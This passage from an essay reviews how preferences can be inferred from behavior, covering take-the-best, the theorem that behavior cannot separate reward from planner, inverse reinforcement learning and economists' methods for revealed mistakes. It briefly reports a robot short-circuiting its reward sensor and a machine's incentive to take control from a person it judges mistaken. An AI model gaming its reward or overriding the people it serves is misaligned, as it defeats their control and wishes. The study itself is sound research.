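Take-the-best can also arise from what people believe. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) study predictions such as which of two football teams will win. The attributes are cues, like league position or home advantage, and take-the-best ranks them by validity, which is the share of correct predictions among the comparisons in which a cue favored one side. Linear regression weighs all the cues together and allows for overlap between cues such as league position and recent goals, which carry much of the same information.

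Bayesian inference combines a prior, the beliefs held before seeing the data, with the data. Parpart and colleagues' Bayesian model makes one prediction of the result for each cue. Each prediction can also draw on the other cues, but the prior pulls their contributions towards zero. If the prior has no strength, every prediction equals the one from ordinary regression. As its strength grows without limit, each prediction comes to depend on its own cue alone, with a weight of twice that cue's validity minus one. The model then follows the prediction that is largest in absolute value. That prediction belongs to the most valid cue that favors either side, so the model gives the same answer as take-the-best.

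For example, suppose a cue with validity 0.8 favors Germany and two cues with validity 0.75 favor England. The three predictions have sizes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so the model picks Germany, although the two for England add up to more. Following the largest prediction is an assumption separate from the infinitely strong prior. If the model instead counts how many predictions favor each side, the same prior leads to tallying, a heuristic that gives every cue one vote, and England wins two to one. The prior explains why the model ignores the overlap between cues, but the model relies on a single cue because it follows the largest prediction.

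Parpart and colleagues tested the model on 20 datasets that psychologists had used to show heuristics beating regression, and in every one a prior of intermediate strength predicted best. In the data on house prices, take-the-best had beaten ordinary regression after training on 20 comparisons but lost to it after training on 100. A strong prior prevents regression from fitting chance patterns when there is little data, but it also stops the heuristic from learning when there is more. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2022) built take-the-best into a prior more directly. Its models start from weights that double with each rank, such as 1, 2 and 4, and let the data change them. On the same 20 datasets, these models predicted reasonably well however strong the prior was.

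These studies concern judgments that can eventually be checked against the result of a match or a sale price, whereas a commuter's preference between time and money can't be checked this way. But many attributes matter to people only as signs of something else, which adds another cause of lexicographic choice. A commuter might always take the trip with the fewest changes because she believes changes make her late. She may have no strict priority on avoiding changes and find it easy to look at the rest of the timetable. Better information about delays could alter her choices without altering her wants or deliberation costs, and an adviser who had that information should use it.

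### Whether ignoring information can be optimal

Parpart and colleagues argue that, without limits on computation, discarding information is never optimal, because a person can always keep it and give it the small weight that a suitable prior implies. They reject the view of some psychologists that people would gain nothing from complex strategies even if thinking took no time or effort. Heuristics beat regression in some tests only because ordinary regression has no prior and relies too heavily on the data.

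Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* examines the assumptions behind the related principle that free information cannot hurt. The principle requires, among other things, that the person will choose the best option given what she learns and that her preferences will not change. It can fail in games, because other players react to what she knows. In one example, a player earns 2 if neither side knows the state of the world and at most 1.5 if she alone knows it, since her opponent then plays more defensively. Wheeler argues that the principle can also fail for someone deciding alone if her uncertainty is represented by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. These exceptions give the commuter little reason to avoid looking at a fare.

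If she does ignore a relevant fare, then better judgment is a poor explanation, and deliberation cost becomes more likely, as do habit and a mistaken belief that fares hardly differ. But her choices may not show that she ignored it. Parpart and colleagues raise two possibilities. Weighing everything properly may be too demanding, in which case heuristics save effort but lose some accuracy. Or the brain may weigh everything, and heuristics fit people's choices only because they closely mimic what it does. The agreement rates that Şimşek found suggest how easily this could happen. An analyst who infers a deliberation cost from lexicographic choices therefore needs evidence that the person left out the later attributes, since someone who weighed them and found them too minor to change the choice has already done the deliberation.

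## The proof that behavior alone cannot separate reward from planner

Whether the commuter weighed the fares or ignored them is a question about her planner. An observer who knew either what she wanted or how her planner worked could use her choices to learn about the other. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer who knows neither can learn from a person's choices. They assumed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any survey provides, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

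### Policies, planners and rewards

The proof uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions, without its rewards. The model consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In the small model with options X and Y, a state is one of the nine ways X and Y can compare, and the two actions are taking X and taking Y.

A policy π assigns one action to each state, and a reward function *R* assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner *p* maps every reward function to a policy, so it specifies what the person would do if she wanted something else, as well as what she does given what she actually wants. As before, a pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with π if *p*(*R*) = π.

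*Theorem 1.* For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. For every planner *p* and every policy π that *p* can produce, there is a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

*Proof.* Let *p* return π for every reward function. Then *p*(*R*) = π. The second statement is just the definition of *p* being able to produce π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it means that no policy rules out any reward function. The commuter may want speed, delay, high fares or nothing at all, because each of these can be paired with a planner that produces the same bookings.

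An observer might hope that her choices at least make some reward functions more probable than others. The probability of seeing π if her reward function is *R* is

P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*),

where the sum runs over all planners. The first factor is 1 if *p*(*R*) = π and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability that she has planner *p*, and the observer has to bring it from somewhere other than her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann liken this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never imply what ought to be without a further premise.

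### How much an adviser could lose

A theorem about faulty reward signals shows how much this ignorance can matter. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed rewards may differ from the true ones. One example is a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and so observes the maximum reward there. They prove that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

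The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward of *r* in one world becomes 1 − *r* in the other. The corruption also changes, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way. Suppose that over *t* steps in the first world, the best possible total reward is *M*, the worst is *m*, and the agent gets *G*. In the mirror world, the best possible total is *t* − *m*, and the agent gets *t* − *G*. Its regret is *M* − *G* in the first world and *G* − *m* in the second. These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more. The theorem follows from applying this to the world where *M* − *m* is largest.

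Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behavior as a corrupted signal of what she wants, which makes the same bound apply to anyone who acts on her behalf. Suppose the travel app must book one of two trips, and one of them is worth 1 to the commuter and the other 0. If it always books the faster trip, its regret could be 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1/2 whichever trip she wants, and no other method guarantees less. (The paper's introduction describes the potential regret as near-maximal, but the theorem guarantees only half.)

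Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards. Allowing every planner likewise removes any connection between behavior and reward. Computer scientists call such results no-free-lunch theorems, and the usual way around them is to assume that simpler hypotheses are more probable. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this assumption doesn't work here.

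### Absurd pairs that fit any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann start from three pairs of planner and reward function that are compatible with any policy, which they call degenerate. They use a greedy planner, *p*g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function, *R*π, which gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

- (*p*π, 0): the person wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless of what she wants.
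- (*p*g, *R*π): the person wants only to do exactly what she does, and she succeeds every time.
- (−*p*g, −*R*π): the person wants to avoid doing what she does, and her planner always takes the worst action.

In the first two pairs the person never makes a mistake, and in the third she never does anything else.

A fourth kind of pair reverses a sensible explanation. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before acting on it, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If (*p*, *R*) is compatible with π, so is (−*p*, −*R*), because the two changes of sign cancel. For example, someone who seems to want short, cheap journeys might instead want long, expensive ones and be consistently wrong about how to get them.

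### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

To test whether simplicity excludes such pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A thousand zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no such short program.

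Any compatible pair contains all the information in π, since applying the planner to the reward function yields π. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than π, and the degenerate pairs contain π and very little else. To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

1. Run a pair to obtain its policy.
2. Turn a policy into a planner that ignores its input.
3. Turn a policy into the reward function *R*π.
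4. Attach the zero reward function to a planner.
5. Attach the greedy planner to a reward function.
6. Reverse both signs of a pair.

Combinations of these operations turn any compatible pair into each of the degenerate ones. A programming language is *c*-reasonable if each of these combinations, and reversing the signs alone, adds at most *c* to any pair's complexity. Two pairs have comparable complexity if their complexities differ by at most *c*.

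In such a language, the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs compatible with π (Proposition 7). Running the simplest compatible pair produces π, and a degenerate pair can then be built from π. By the condition on the language, this new pair is at most *c* more complex than the simplest one. A pair and its sign-reversed version also have comparable complexity (Proposition 8), because reversing the signs in either direction adds at most *c*.

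Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time might not exclude the pair (*p*g, *R*π). Its planner is slow because it runs the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a slightly longer planner could recognize a reward function of this form and run the policy only once. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows the zero reward, and limiting only that of the planner still allows the greedy planner. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but someone could get around this by using one degenerate pair for half the states and another for the rest.

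Propositions 7 and 8 leave open whether the planner-reward pair that people would consider reasonable is also among the simplest. Conjecture 9 is that it isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it, partly because a proof would need an exact definition of "reasonable", which would probably solve the original problem.

One of their three arguments is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of numerical detail about human error. In a well-known experiment, the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify the size of this effect for every product and person. But these details also show up in behavior, so they make the policy complex as well.

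The second argument is therefore more important, because it concerns information that the policy does not contain. Observers disagree about what counts as an error. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, is rational, and some change their minds when they hear the case for the other answer. Choosing one reasonable planner-reward pair thus means choosing among judgments that the policy does not settle. The third argument is that philosophers and scientists have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this argument as only indicative.

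If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity counts against the reasonable pair. If it is false, the reasonable pair may be about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would still give little reason to choose it over them.

### Two reasonable pairs for one lexicographic policy

Lexicographic choice is a harder case than the degenerate pairs, which common sense might rule out as absurd. Let π be the lexicographic policy in the nine-state model. It selects the option that is better on attribute 1, uses attribute 2 to break ties, and selects X if the options are equal on both.

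Under the strict-priority explanation, the pair is (*p*g, *R*S). Because each attribute has so few levels, weights of 7 and 2 represent a strict priority exactly. *R*S can therefore set the reward for taking X to 7 × (X's advantage on attribute 1) + 2 × (X's advantage on attribute 2), and the reward for taking Y to zero. Dividing every reward by 13 would keep them between −1 and 1. Her choice doesn't affect which options she sees next, so the greedy planner is also the fully rational one.

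Under the cost explanation, the pair is (*p*C, *R*C). The reward function *R*C has weights of 3 and 2. The planner *p*C is the procedure that the cost-driven person follows in the worked example, with a cost of 1.5, so *p*C(*R*C) = π.

The table lists these two pairs alongside the degenerate and sign-reversed ones. An adviser who can see both attributes and wants to maximize the person's reward function would give different advice depending on which of the two pairs is true.

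| Pair | Advice when one option is at least as good on both attributes and better on one | Advice when the attributes conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority, (*p*g, *R*S) | The better option | The option better on attribute 1 |
| Deliberation cost, (*p*C, *R*C) | The better option | The option better on attribute 2 |
| Indifferent planner, (*p*π, 0) | Either | Either |
| Policy as reward, (*p*g, *R*π) | The better option | The option better on attribute 1 |
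| Opposite of the policy, (−*p*g, −*R*π) | The worse option | The option better on attribute 2 |
| Strict priority reversed, (−*p*g, −*R*S) | The worse option | The option better on attribute 2 |
| Deliberation cost reversed, (−*p*C, −*R*C) | The worse option | The option better on attribute 1 |

Suppose the adviser assumes that the person would rather have more of each attribute than less. For the commuter, this means preferring the cheaper of two equally fast trips and the faster of two equally expensive ones. Few people would object to this assumption, and it excludes four of the seven pairs: the indifferent planner, the opposite of the policy and both reversed pairs. It also determines the advice in six of the nine states. In one other state, the advice doesn't matter because the options tie on every attribute.

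In the remaining two states the attributes conflict, and strict priority and deliberation cost imply opposite advice even though both satisfy the assumption. The pair with the policy as its reward also satisfies it, but implies the same advice as strict priority in every state. The assumption therefore excludes the absurd explanations but not the two that people disagree about.

The adviser needs a normative assumption about this particular person to choose between the two pairs, and that assumption also affects who makes the decision. The adviser has no reason to depart from her choices if the strict-priority pair is true, but can do better by overruling her if the cost pair is true. Armstrong and Mindermann point out the general danger that a machine built to serve a person's preferences has an incentive to take control away from her if it attributes errors to her.

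### What the theorem does not settle

The theorem does not determine which of the two reasonable pairs is simpler. For this policy alone, strict priority probably has the shorter description, since its planner needs no beliefs, no deliberation cost and no calculation of the value of information. But Conjecture 9 concerns all of a human's behavior, and a nine-state policy is too small to illustrate it. Costly deliberation could be the simpler explanation of a larger record of behavior. If the commuter also bought the first acceptable phone she saw and never compared insurance policies, one deliberation cost might account for choices that would otherwise need a separate strict priority in each market.

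A difference in simplicity would also matter in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will change the relative probability of two such theories, but anyone who only wants predictions can use either. The commuter's two pairs also predict the same choices, but the app can't treat them as interchangeable, because it would book a different trip depending on which one it used.

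The theorem also leaves open whether an observer could separate reward from planner by restricting the set of planners. Suppose the person's planner works like *p*C but with an unknown cost *c*, and that the weight on attribute 2 is still 2 while the weight on attribute 1 is *w*. By the formulas in the worked example, she chooses lexicographically if *c* is between 2 − *w*/3 and 2. Her choices therefore narrow *w* and *c* to a region but do not identify either. The region includes both a weight of 7 with no cost and a weight of 3 with a cost of 1.5.

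Within this restricted set, the lower bound on the weight *w* is 6 − 3*c*, so it depends on the assumed cost *c*. If looking costs nothing, *w* must be above 6, and if it costs 1.5, *w* must be above 1.5. If displaying attribute 2 sets *c* to zero, an experiment that displays it would show whether *w* is above or below 6. Restricting the set of planners can thus make an experiment informative even when the restriction and existing choices together can't settle the question.

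*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats a more general version of this problem. The agent chooses how much costly information to acquire, and the observer sees it act in several environments with different rewards. A set of linear inequalities is satisfied if and only if some utility function and information cost can explain the agent's actions. The solutions form a set of possible utilities and costs, like the region for *w* and *c*. Economists have also studied how to infer preferences and mistakes together.

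If the observer drops the restriction, the free display no longer separates the two explanations, because Theorem 1 also applies to a policy that covers choices with and without the display. For example, if choices stay the same when the display is added, a habit of stopping at attribute 1 fits them as well as a strict priority does, and the observer needs an assumption about planners to reject the habit.

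### Objections and replies

Many people first respond to the theorem by pointing out that humans infer each other's motives all the time, usually from much less than a complete policy. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider et al., 2025) cites experiments in which people had little trouble recognizing and allowing for one another's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people's judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observing behavior.

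This reply explains how people can agree, but agreement doesn't make their assumptions correct. It is also less reassuring about lexicographic choice than about everyday motives. Shared assumptions are most reliable in cases that people have had to get right, such as whether someone is angry or hungry, and few people have ever needed to distinguish a strict priority from a reluctance to compare fares. A friend who saw the commuter take the faster trip two dozen times would probably conclude that speed matters most to her, whichever pair of reward and planner is true.

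In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong weighs the theorem against this intuition. A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that the mathematics does not connect values to anything observable. If reward functions are only labels in a formula, we should not expect behavior to determine them. The appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper suggests looking at how a decision came about as one way to supply this connection.

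In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and have judged from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but the action is the same. If Alice were a program, one version would call if her cards suggested that she would probably win, and the other would call if Bob's behavior suggested that she would probably lose. Reading the program could reveal which version she was, provided that its parts did what their names suggest. For the commuter, the equivalent would be evidence of whether she considered the fares before she chose.

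Such evidence has limits, because even a complete description of a process may fit several reward functions. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one button until someone outside presses a switch, then press another button until someone presses the switch again. The agent might value pressing the first button and malfunction after the switch, or it might value obeying the switch, and the algorithm doesn't determine which.

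#### Whether the language condition carries the result

Propositions 7 and 8 follow almost immediately from the definition of a *c*-reasonable language, so a critic could object that they depend entirely on that definition. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the claims are false in some languages. For example, a language could represent the true pair by the single symbol 0 and every other pair by a very long string. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and how to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

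They defend this by arguing that the six operations are short in ordinary programming languages. A greedy planner needs little more than a loop that stores the best action so far. Anyone designing a language to make the human pair short would already have to know which pair that was, so the language would contain the normative assumption.

The tolerance *c* is easier to criticize. A common kind of simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of complexity. If *c* is 10, two pairs that differ by ten bits count as comparable, yet such a prior makes one about a thousand times more probable than the other. Simplicity might therefore strongly favor a pair over its sign-reversed version. But it might favor the wrong one, since a program that picks the largest number is no longer than one that picks the smallest.

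#### Whether limited resources restrict the planners

A more constructive objection is that real planners are not arbitrary. Resource-rational models assume that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This assumption would exclude the indifferent planner and most other strange ones. The planner *p*C is a simple example of a resource-rational model.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this approach could in theory recast many biases as efficient uses of computation in the environments where humans evolved, and so supply prior probabilities for planners. But they consider this extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

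The second doubt applies to models that derive the planner from evolution. It is weaker against a model that estimates a commuter's cost of comparing fares from her own behavior and measures that cost against her own goals. Such a model must still assume that she deliberates efficiently given her goals, which her choices can't establish. Both a strict priority and a deliberation cost also remain possible explanations under this model, as the region for *w* and *c* shows.

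*More Than Irrational* (2025) illustrates how much these models have to specify. It attributes irrational behavior to imperfect memory and infers hidden features of an agent's memory from its actions. To do so, it assumes that both the agent and the observer know how the environment works. It concedes in its conclusion that the memory model in its experiments is probably too simple for realistically sophisticated agents.

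Assuming the wrong planner can be worse than assuming an imprecise one. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that an incorrect model of behavior almost always leads to incorrect reward functions. They also cite a result that, in problems with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They propose collecting behavior from tasks where the reward is already known and using it to learn how behavior relates to reward. This replaces an assumption about planners with the assumption that people behave the same way in the new tasks. Applying the method to the commuter would first require a set of commuters whose true exchange rates between time and money were known.

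### What behavior reveals under stronger assumptions

Much of the research on inferring preferences avoids the theorem by assuming that people choose optimally. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews two fields that do this, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both fields study decisions over time. When a person doesn't always act the same way in the same observed state, both fields attribute the variation either to factors the observer can't see or to some randomness in her policy.

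Even then, behavior does not determine rewards. In the standard model, the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference between their values. The nine-state model has 18 rewards, one for each action in each state, but the probabilities of choosing X provide only nine numbers. Economists often address this by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Setting the reward for Y to zero, for example, would leave nine unknowns. Rawat and Rust warn that a model that gets this assumption wrong can fit every choice perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

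They give an example that closely resembles the pair with the policy as its reward. An analyst can always set the reward of an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The resulting model fits her behavior perfectly and makes all of it optimal, but it mixes her expectations about the future into her estimated rewards. If the environment changes, her expectations change too, and the estimated rewards no longer predict her choices. Observing her in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant, but only if she chooses optimally in both.

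Inference of this kind can still be useful on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system that Google Maps researchers trained on 110 million trips to learn which routes travelers prefer. They report that it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. If a good route is one that travelers tend to choose, such a system has to model only their policy, not their reasons. The reasons matter in deciding whether an app should recommend something that travelers would not have chosen.

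The opposite case, in which the observer knows what an agent wants but not what it believes, is also difficult. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an AI system will do in a new environment if it maximizes a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in a familiar one. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and its new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit the system's past behavior equally well. In one, the first treatment has an 80% chance of a good outcome for the new patients and the second has 20%. In the other, the chances are 40% and 80%, so the system would choose the second treatment instead.

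Bellot and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which past behavior rules out at least one decision. In the medical example, they measure the system's preference between two treatments by the difference in the expected utility it assigns to them, which must lie between −1 and 1. Past behavior shows that the first treatment's advantage is at least −0.4, which narrows the range but is not enough to predict the choice. If the observer knows only that the utility the system pursues usually agrees with the one on record, the bound loosens to −0.64. With no assumption connecting the two utilities, the bound falls to −1, and past behavior gives no information about the choice.

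A false belief could also lead the commuter to choose lexicographically. Suppose her weights are 3 and 2 and her looking cost is only 0.1, but she believes that attribute 2 never differs by more than one step. She would then see no point in looking at attribute 2 unless attribute 1 tied, so she would choose lexicographically, at least until she learned otherwise from the ties. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this belief is part of her planner, so it gives one more reasonable planner-reward pair for the same policy.

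Rawat and Rust observe that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who optimize imperfectly, or on telling whether they fail because they can't optimize or because their beliefs are wrong. An adviser has to act on one explanation, and the right help depends on which is true. A commuter who finds fares tedious to compare needs someone to compare them for her, whereas one who wrongly believes that fares hardly vary may need to be told only once that they do.

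## How economists infer preferences and mistakes together

To help the commuter, an adviser has to separate what the commuter wants from what prevents her from getting it. Some economists try to infer both from the same choices by adding assumptions that they cannot test with those choices.

### Why even a rational person's choices do not reveal her welfare

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) start from the claim that any pattern of behavior, combined with any claim about which situations make a person better off, is consistent with utility maximization. This holds even if the person never makes a mistake, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards allows for irrational planners. Her well-being may depend on the options she had as well as the one she chose, and her choices from one menu don't reveal whether she would be happier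 with another menu.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, turn this into a theorem. Let *h*(*x* | *X*) be how happy a person is when she picks option *x* from menu *X*. She is rational if her pick from each menu has the highest *h* on that menu. Then for any collection of menus, any picks from them and any menu *Z* in the collection, some *h* makes every pick rational and *Z* the menu that makes her happiest. We can build such an *h* by starting with any *h* that makes the picks rational and adding a large enough constant to *h*(*x* | *Z*) for every option *x* in *Z*. This makes *Z* the best menu to face without changing how she ranks the options within it, so her pick stays the same.

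For example, someone who always shares money when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and be happier if she never had the opportunity. Letting her choose whether to have the opportunity may not help, because declining it is itself a refusal to share. Similarly, the commuter might be happiest with only one trip available and nothing to compare.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that a person's happiness with an option doesn't depend on what else was on the menu. Kőszegi and Rabin think this is often reasonable, but it is an assumption about psychology that choices can't confirm. They also draw the corollary that any theory of mistakes has the same implications for a person's behavior and welfare as some theory in which she makes no mistakes.

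### Using a known mistake to interpret other choices

Since some untestable assumption is unavoidable, Kőszegi and Rabin look for one that few people would dispute. They find a setting where it is obvious what a person wants and use her choices there to identify her mistake. They then use that mistake to interpret her choices in settings where it is less clear what she wants.

Their main example is a person who bets on a fair coin. The obvious assumption is that she prefers more money to less, however the coin lands.

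| Flips she has seen | Bet she chooses | Bet she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| Three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |
| None | $90 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails |
| None | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $85 on heads, $120 on tails |

With a fair coin, each bet she chooses after a streak is worse than the one she rejects. Both pay $120 half the time, but the other half of the time hers pays $85 and the rejected bet pays $90. Her choice after three heads makes sense only if she thinks tails is more likely. If she maximizes expected money, she must think the probability of tails is above about 54%. She appears to believe the gambler's fallacy, that a side becomes more likely when it hasn't come up for a while.

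Now suppose the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she would rather have 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails than 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. After three tails, she makes the mirror-image choice, and when she has seen no flips, she prefers the bets with 5 pieces of fruit. If she expects the streak to end, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges in the outcome she thinks more likely, so she must like oranges more than apples. In Kőszegi and Rabin's phrase, her preferences are revealed by her behavior even though her behavior does not implement them. Someone who insisted that she was rational might instead conclude that long streaks make her want less fruit.

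The same reasoning shows when restricting her choices would help her. After three heads, she would be better off betting on a new coin, even with prizes of $89 and $84 instead of $90 and $85, because she would then pick the better bet. If she could choose between the coins, she might choose the old one, because it pays slightly more and she thinks she can predict it.

A theory without mistakes could explain all of this by assuming she likes betting against streaks. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it also predicts what she will do in new settings, whereas the assumed taste has to be adjusted after each observation. They add in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) that a useful theory of mistakes will often identify when people don't make those mistakes, because their choices then are the most direct evidence of their preferences.

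They also acknowledge that identifying a mistake may not show which choice better reflects a person's welfare, because the same mistake can have different causes. Suppose a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics, and would choose to do so now, but asks for them during labor. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she wanted to hold out and lacked the self-control.

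### Measuring a deliberation cost and carrying it over

The method applies directly to one explanation of the commuter's choices, namely that she wrongly believes fares hardly vary. An experimenter could offer her the same prize for betting correctly on whether the next two fares will differ by more or less than 50 cents. If she bets on less than 50 cents when most pairs of fares differ by more, she reveals the false belief.

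Kőszegi and Rabin's examples concern mistaken beliefs and predictions, but a similar procedure could measure a deliberation cost. The extension below is not theirs, and its numbers are invented. It first measures the commuter's deliberation cost in a setting where the value of each attribute is known, then uses that cost to interpret her choice of trips.

Suppose the experimenter offers her two cash prizes, X and Y, each the sum of two amounts. She can see that X's first amount is 30 cents higher than Y's. To see the second amounts, she has to do a search as tedious as looking up fares. She knows that Y's second amount is equally likely to be *H* cents higher than X's, the same or *H* cents lower. Both attributes are money, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess what they are worth to her. Without searching, she takes X. Searching gains her *H* − 30 cents in one case out of three, so the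 value of information is (*H* − 30)/3 cents. If she begins to search when *H* passes 90, her deliberation cost is 20 cents.

Now she chooses between two trips, one of which is six minutes faster. She knows that the faster trip is equally likely to cost *F* cents more, the same or *F* cents less. If a minute is worth *v* cents to her, the value of looking up the fares is (*F* − 6*v*)/3 cents, or zero if *F* is smaller than 6*v*. Suppose she always takes the faster trip when *F* is 150, but sometimes takes the slower one when *F* is 210. Looking is therefore worth at most 20 cents to her in the first case and at least 20 cents in the second. So a minute is worth between 15 and 25 cents to her, or €9 to €15 an hour. An analyst who assumed that looking was free would infer €15 to €21 from the same choices.

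The procedure also limits how much a deliberation cost can explain. If the commuter still always took the faster trip when fares could differ by €50, a deliberation cost of 20 cents would explain her choices only if her time was worth at least €494 an hour. She would have to either weight time very heavily relative to money or give it strict priority, unless her deliberation cost was much higher for trips than for prizes.

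That last possibility is the weak point, because the inference assumes that the cost is the same in both settings. Each additional 10 cents of cost in the real setting lowers both bounds on her value of time by €3 an hour. At a cost of 50 cents, the lower bound is zero.

The assumption may not hold here. Adding cents to cents is easier than deciding what six minutes are worth, so the cash task may leave out the hardest part of the deliberation. The commuter may also be in a hurry at the station but not in the laboratory, or may find the search less tedious after practice. The assumption would be more plausible if her deliberation cost were the same in several tasks with known values, particularly if some required her to convert minutes into money at a stated rate, although applying a given rate still differs from working out her own.

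The economist Bernheim has a more general concern, that behavioral theories often predict poorly in contexts unlike those used to fit them. An alternative is to keep the options the same and change only how they are described. In Bernheim's illustration, one asset is $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days, and the other is $24 in 15 days, which is the same amount after rounding. If someone will pay less for the first and also fails a test on compound interest, the difference between the two prices is the most she can lose by misjudging the first asset. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of her attitudes to risk or time. For the commuter, the equivalent would be to offer the same trips with and without the total fare displayed. This would show how her choices differ, but not how high her deliberation cost was.

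### One person before and after fuller deliberation

*Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) develops a theoretical model that also compares a person's choices before and after a change. The person chooses once in the ordinary way and again after a prompt that emphasizes one of two dimensions, while the options and the facts stay the same. Ertemel's example is a household deciding whether to replace a working car or give more to charity, before and after reflecting on the afterlife. But the results apply to any two dimensions on which an observer can rank the options, such as travel time and fare.

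The model has three assumptions:

- In each mode, the person chooses as if from a single ranking of the options, without going in circles.
- In ordinary choice, she never takes an option that is worse on one dimension and no better on the other.
- If the prompt reverses her choice between two options, the new choice must be strictly better on the emphasized dimension.

The model allows the prompt to have no effect, and it doesn't specify how large an advantage on the emphasized dimension must be to outweigh a disadvantage on the other.

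Suppose the commuter can choose from four trips and ordinarily ranks them by time.

| Trip | Minutes | Fare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | €3.00 |
| B | 28 | €2.50 |
| C | 30 | €3.20 |
| D | 32 | €2.00 |

A prompt now emphasizes fares. She ordinarily prefers A and B to C, and both are also cheaper than C, so the prompt cannot reverse either comparison. Every other comparison could go either way, because the trip she ordinarily prefers costs more. That leaves 8 of the 24 possible rankings of the four trips. When all four are available, she might choose A, B or D after the prompt, but not C.

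If a traveler ordinarily prefers one trip to another, and the preferred trip is at least as good on the emphasized dimension, her new ranking must still place it higher. Ertemel proves that the model implies no other restrictions on the new ranking. The model therefore restricts her ranking least when time and fare conflict, which is the case that matters most for lexicographic choice.

The commuter would refute the model if she switched from A to C, or from any trip to a more expensive one. The model also predicts that if she receives a series of prompts, each emphasizing fares at least as much as the last, she will never return to a trip she has abandoned. She could go from A to B to D, but not back to A. Circular choices would also refute the model, and the commuter who compared fares only when trips were less than five minutes apart made such choices before any prompt. A refutation shows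 that at least one assumption is false but not which one.

If she moves from A to D, the model fits, but it doesn't show why she moved. She may have found fares tedious to weigh until the prompt made her do it, or the prompt may have made her care more about money. Ertemel doesn't treat a revised choice as the correction of an error, and the model has no deliberation cost to estimate. The model fits equally well when a person has a strict priority and ignores the prompt. It can be used to test whether a change went in the right direction, which helps to check an intervention but not to identify its mechanism.

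### Inferring preferences when the presentation matters

Researchers often observe each person only once, under one frame, or way of presenting the options. Goldin and Reck use data on a company pension plan to show what researchers can still learn if frames are assigned at random. New employees originally had to sign up, and 49.1% did. From April 1998, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% participated.

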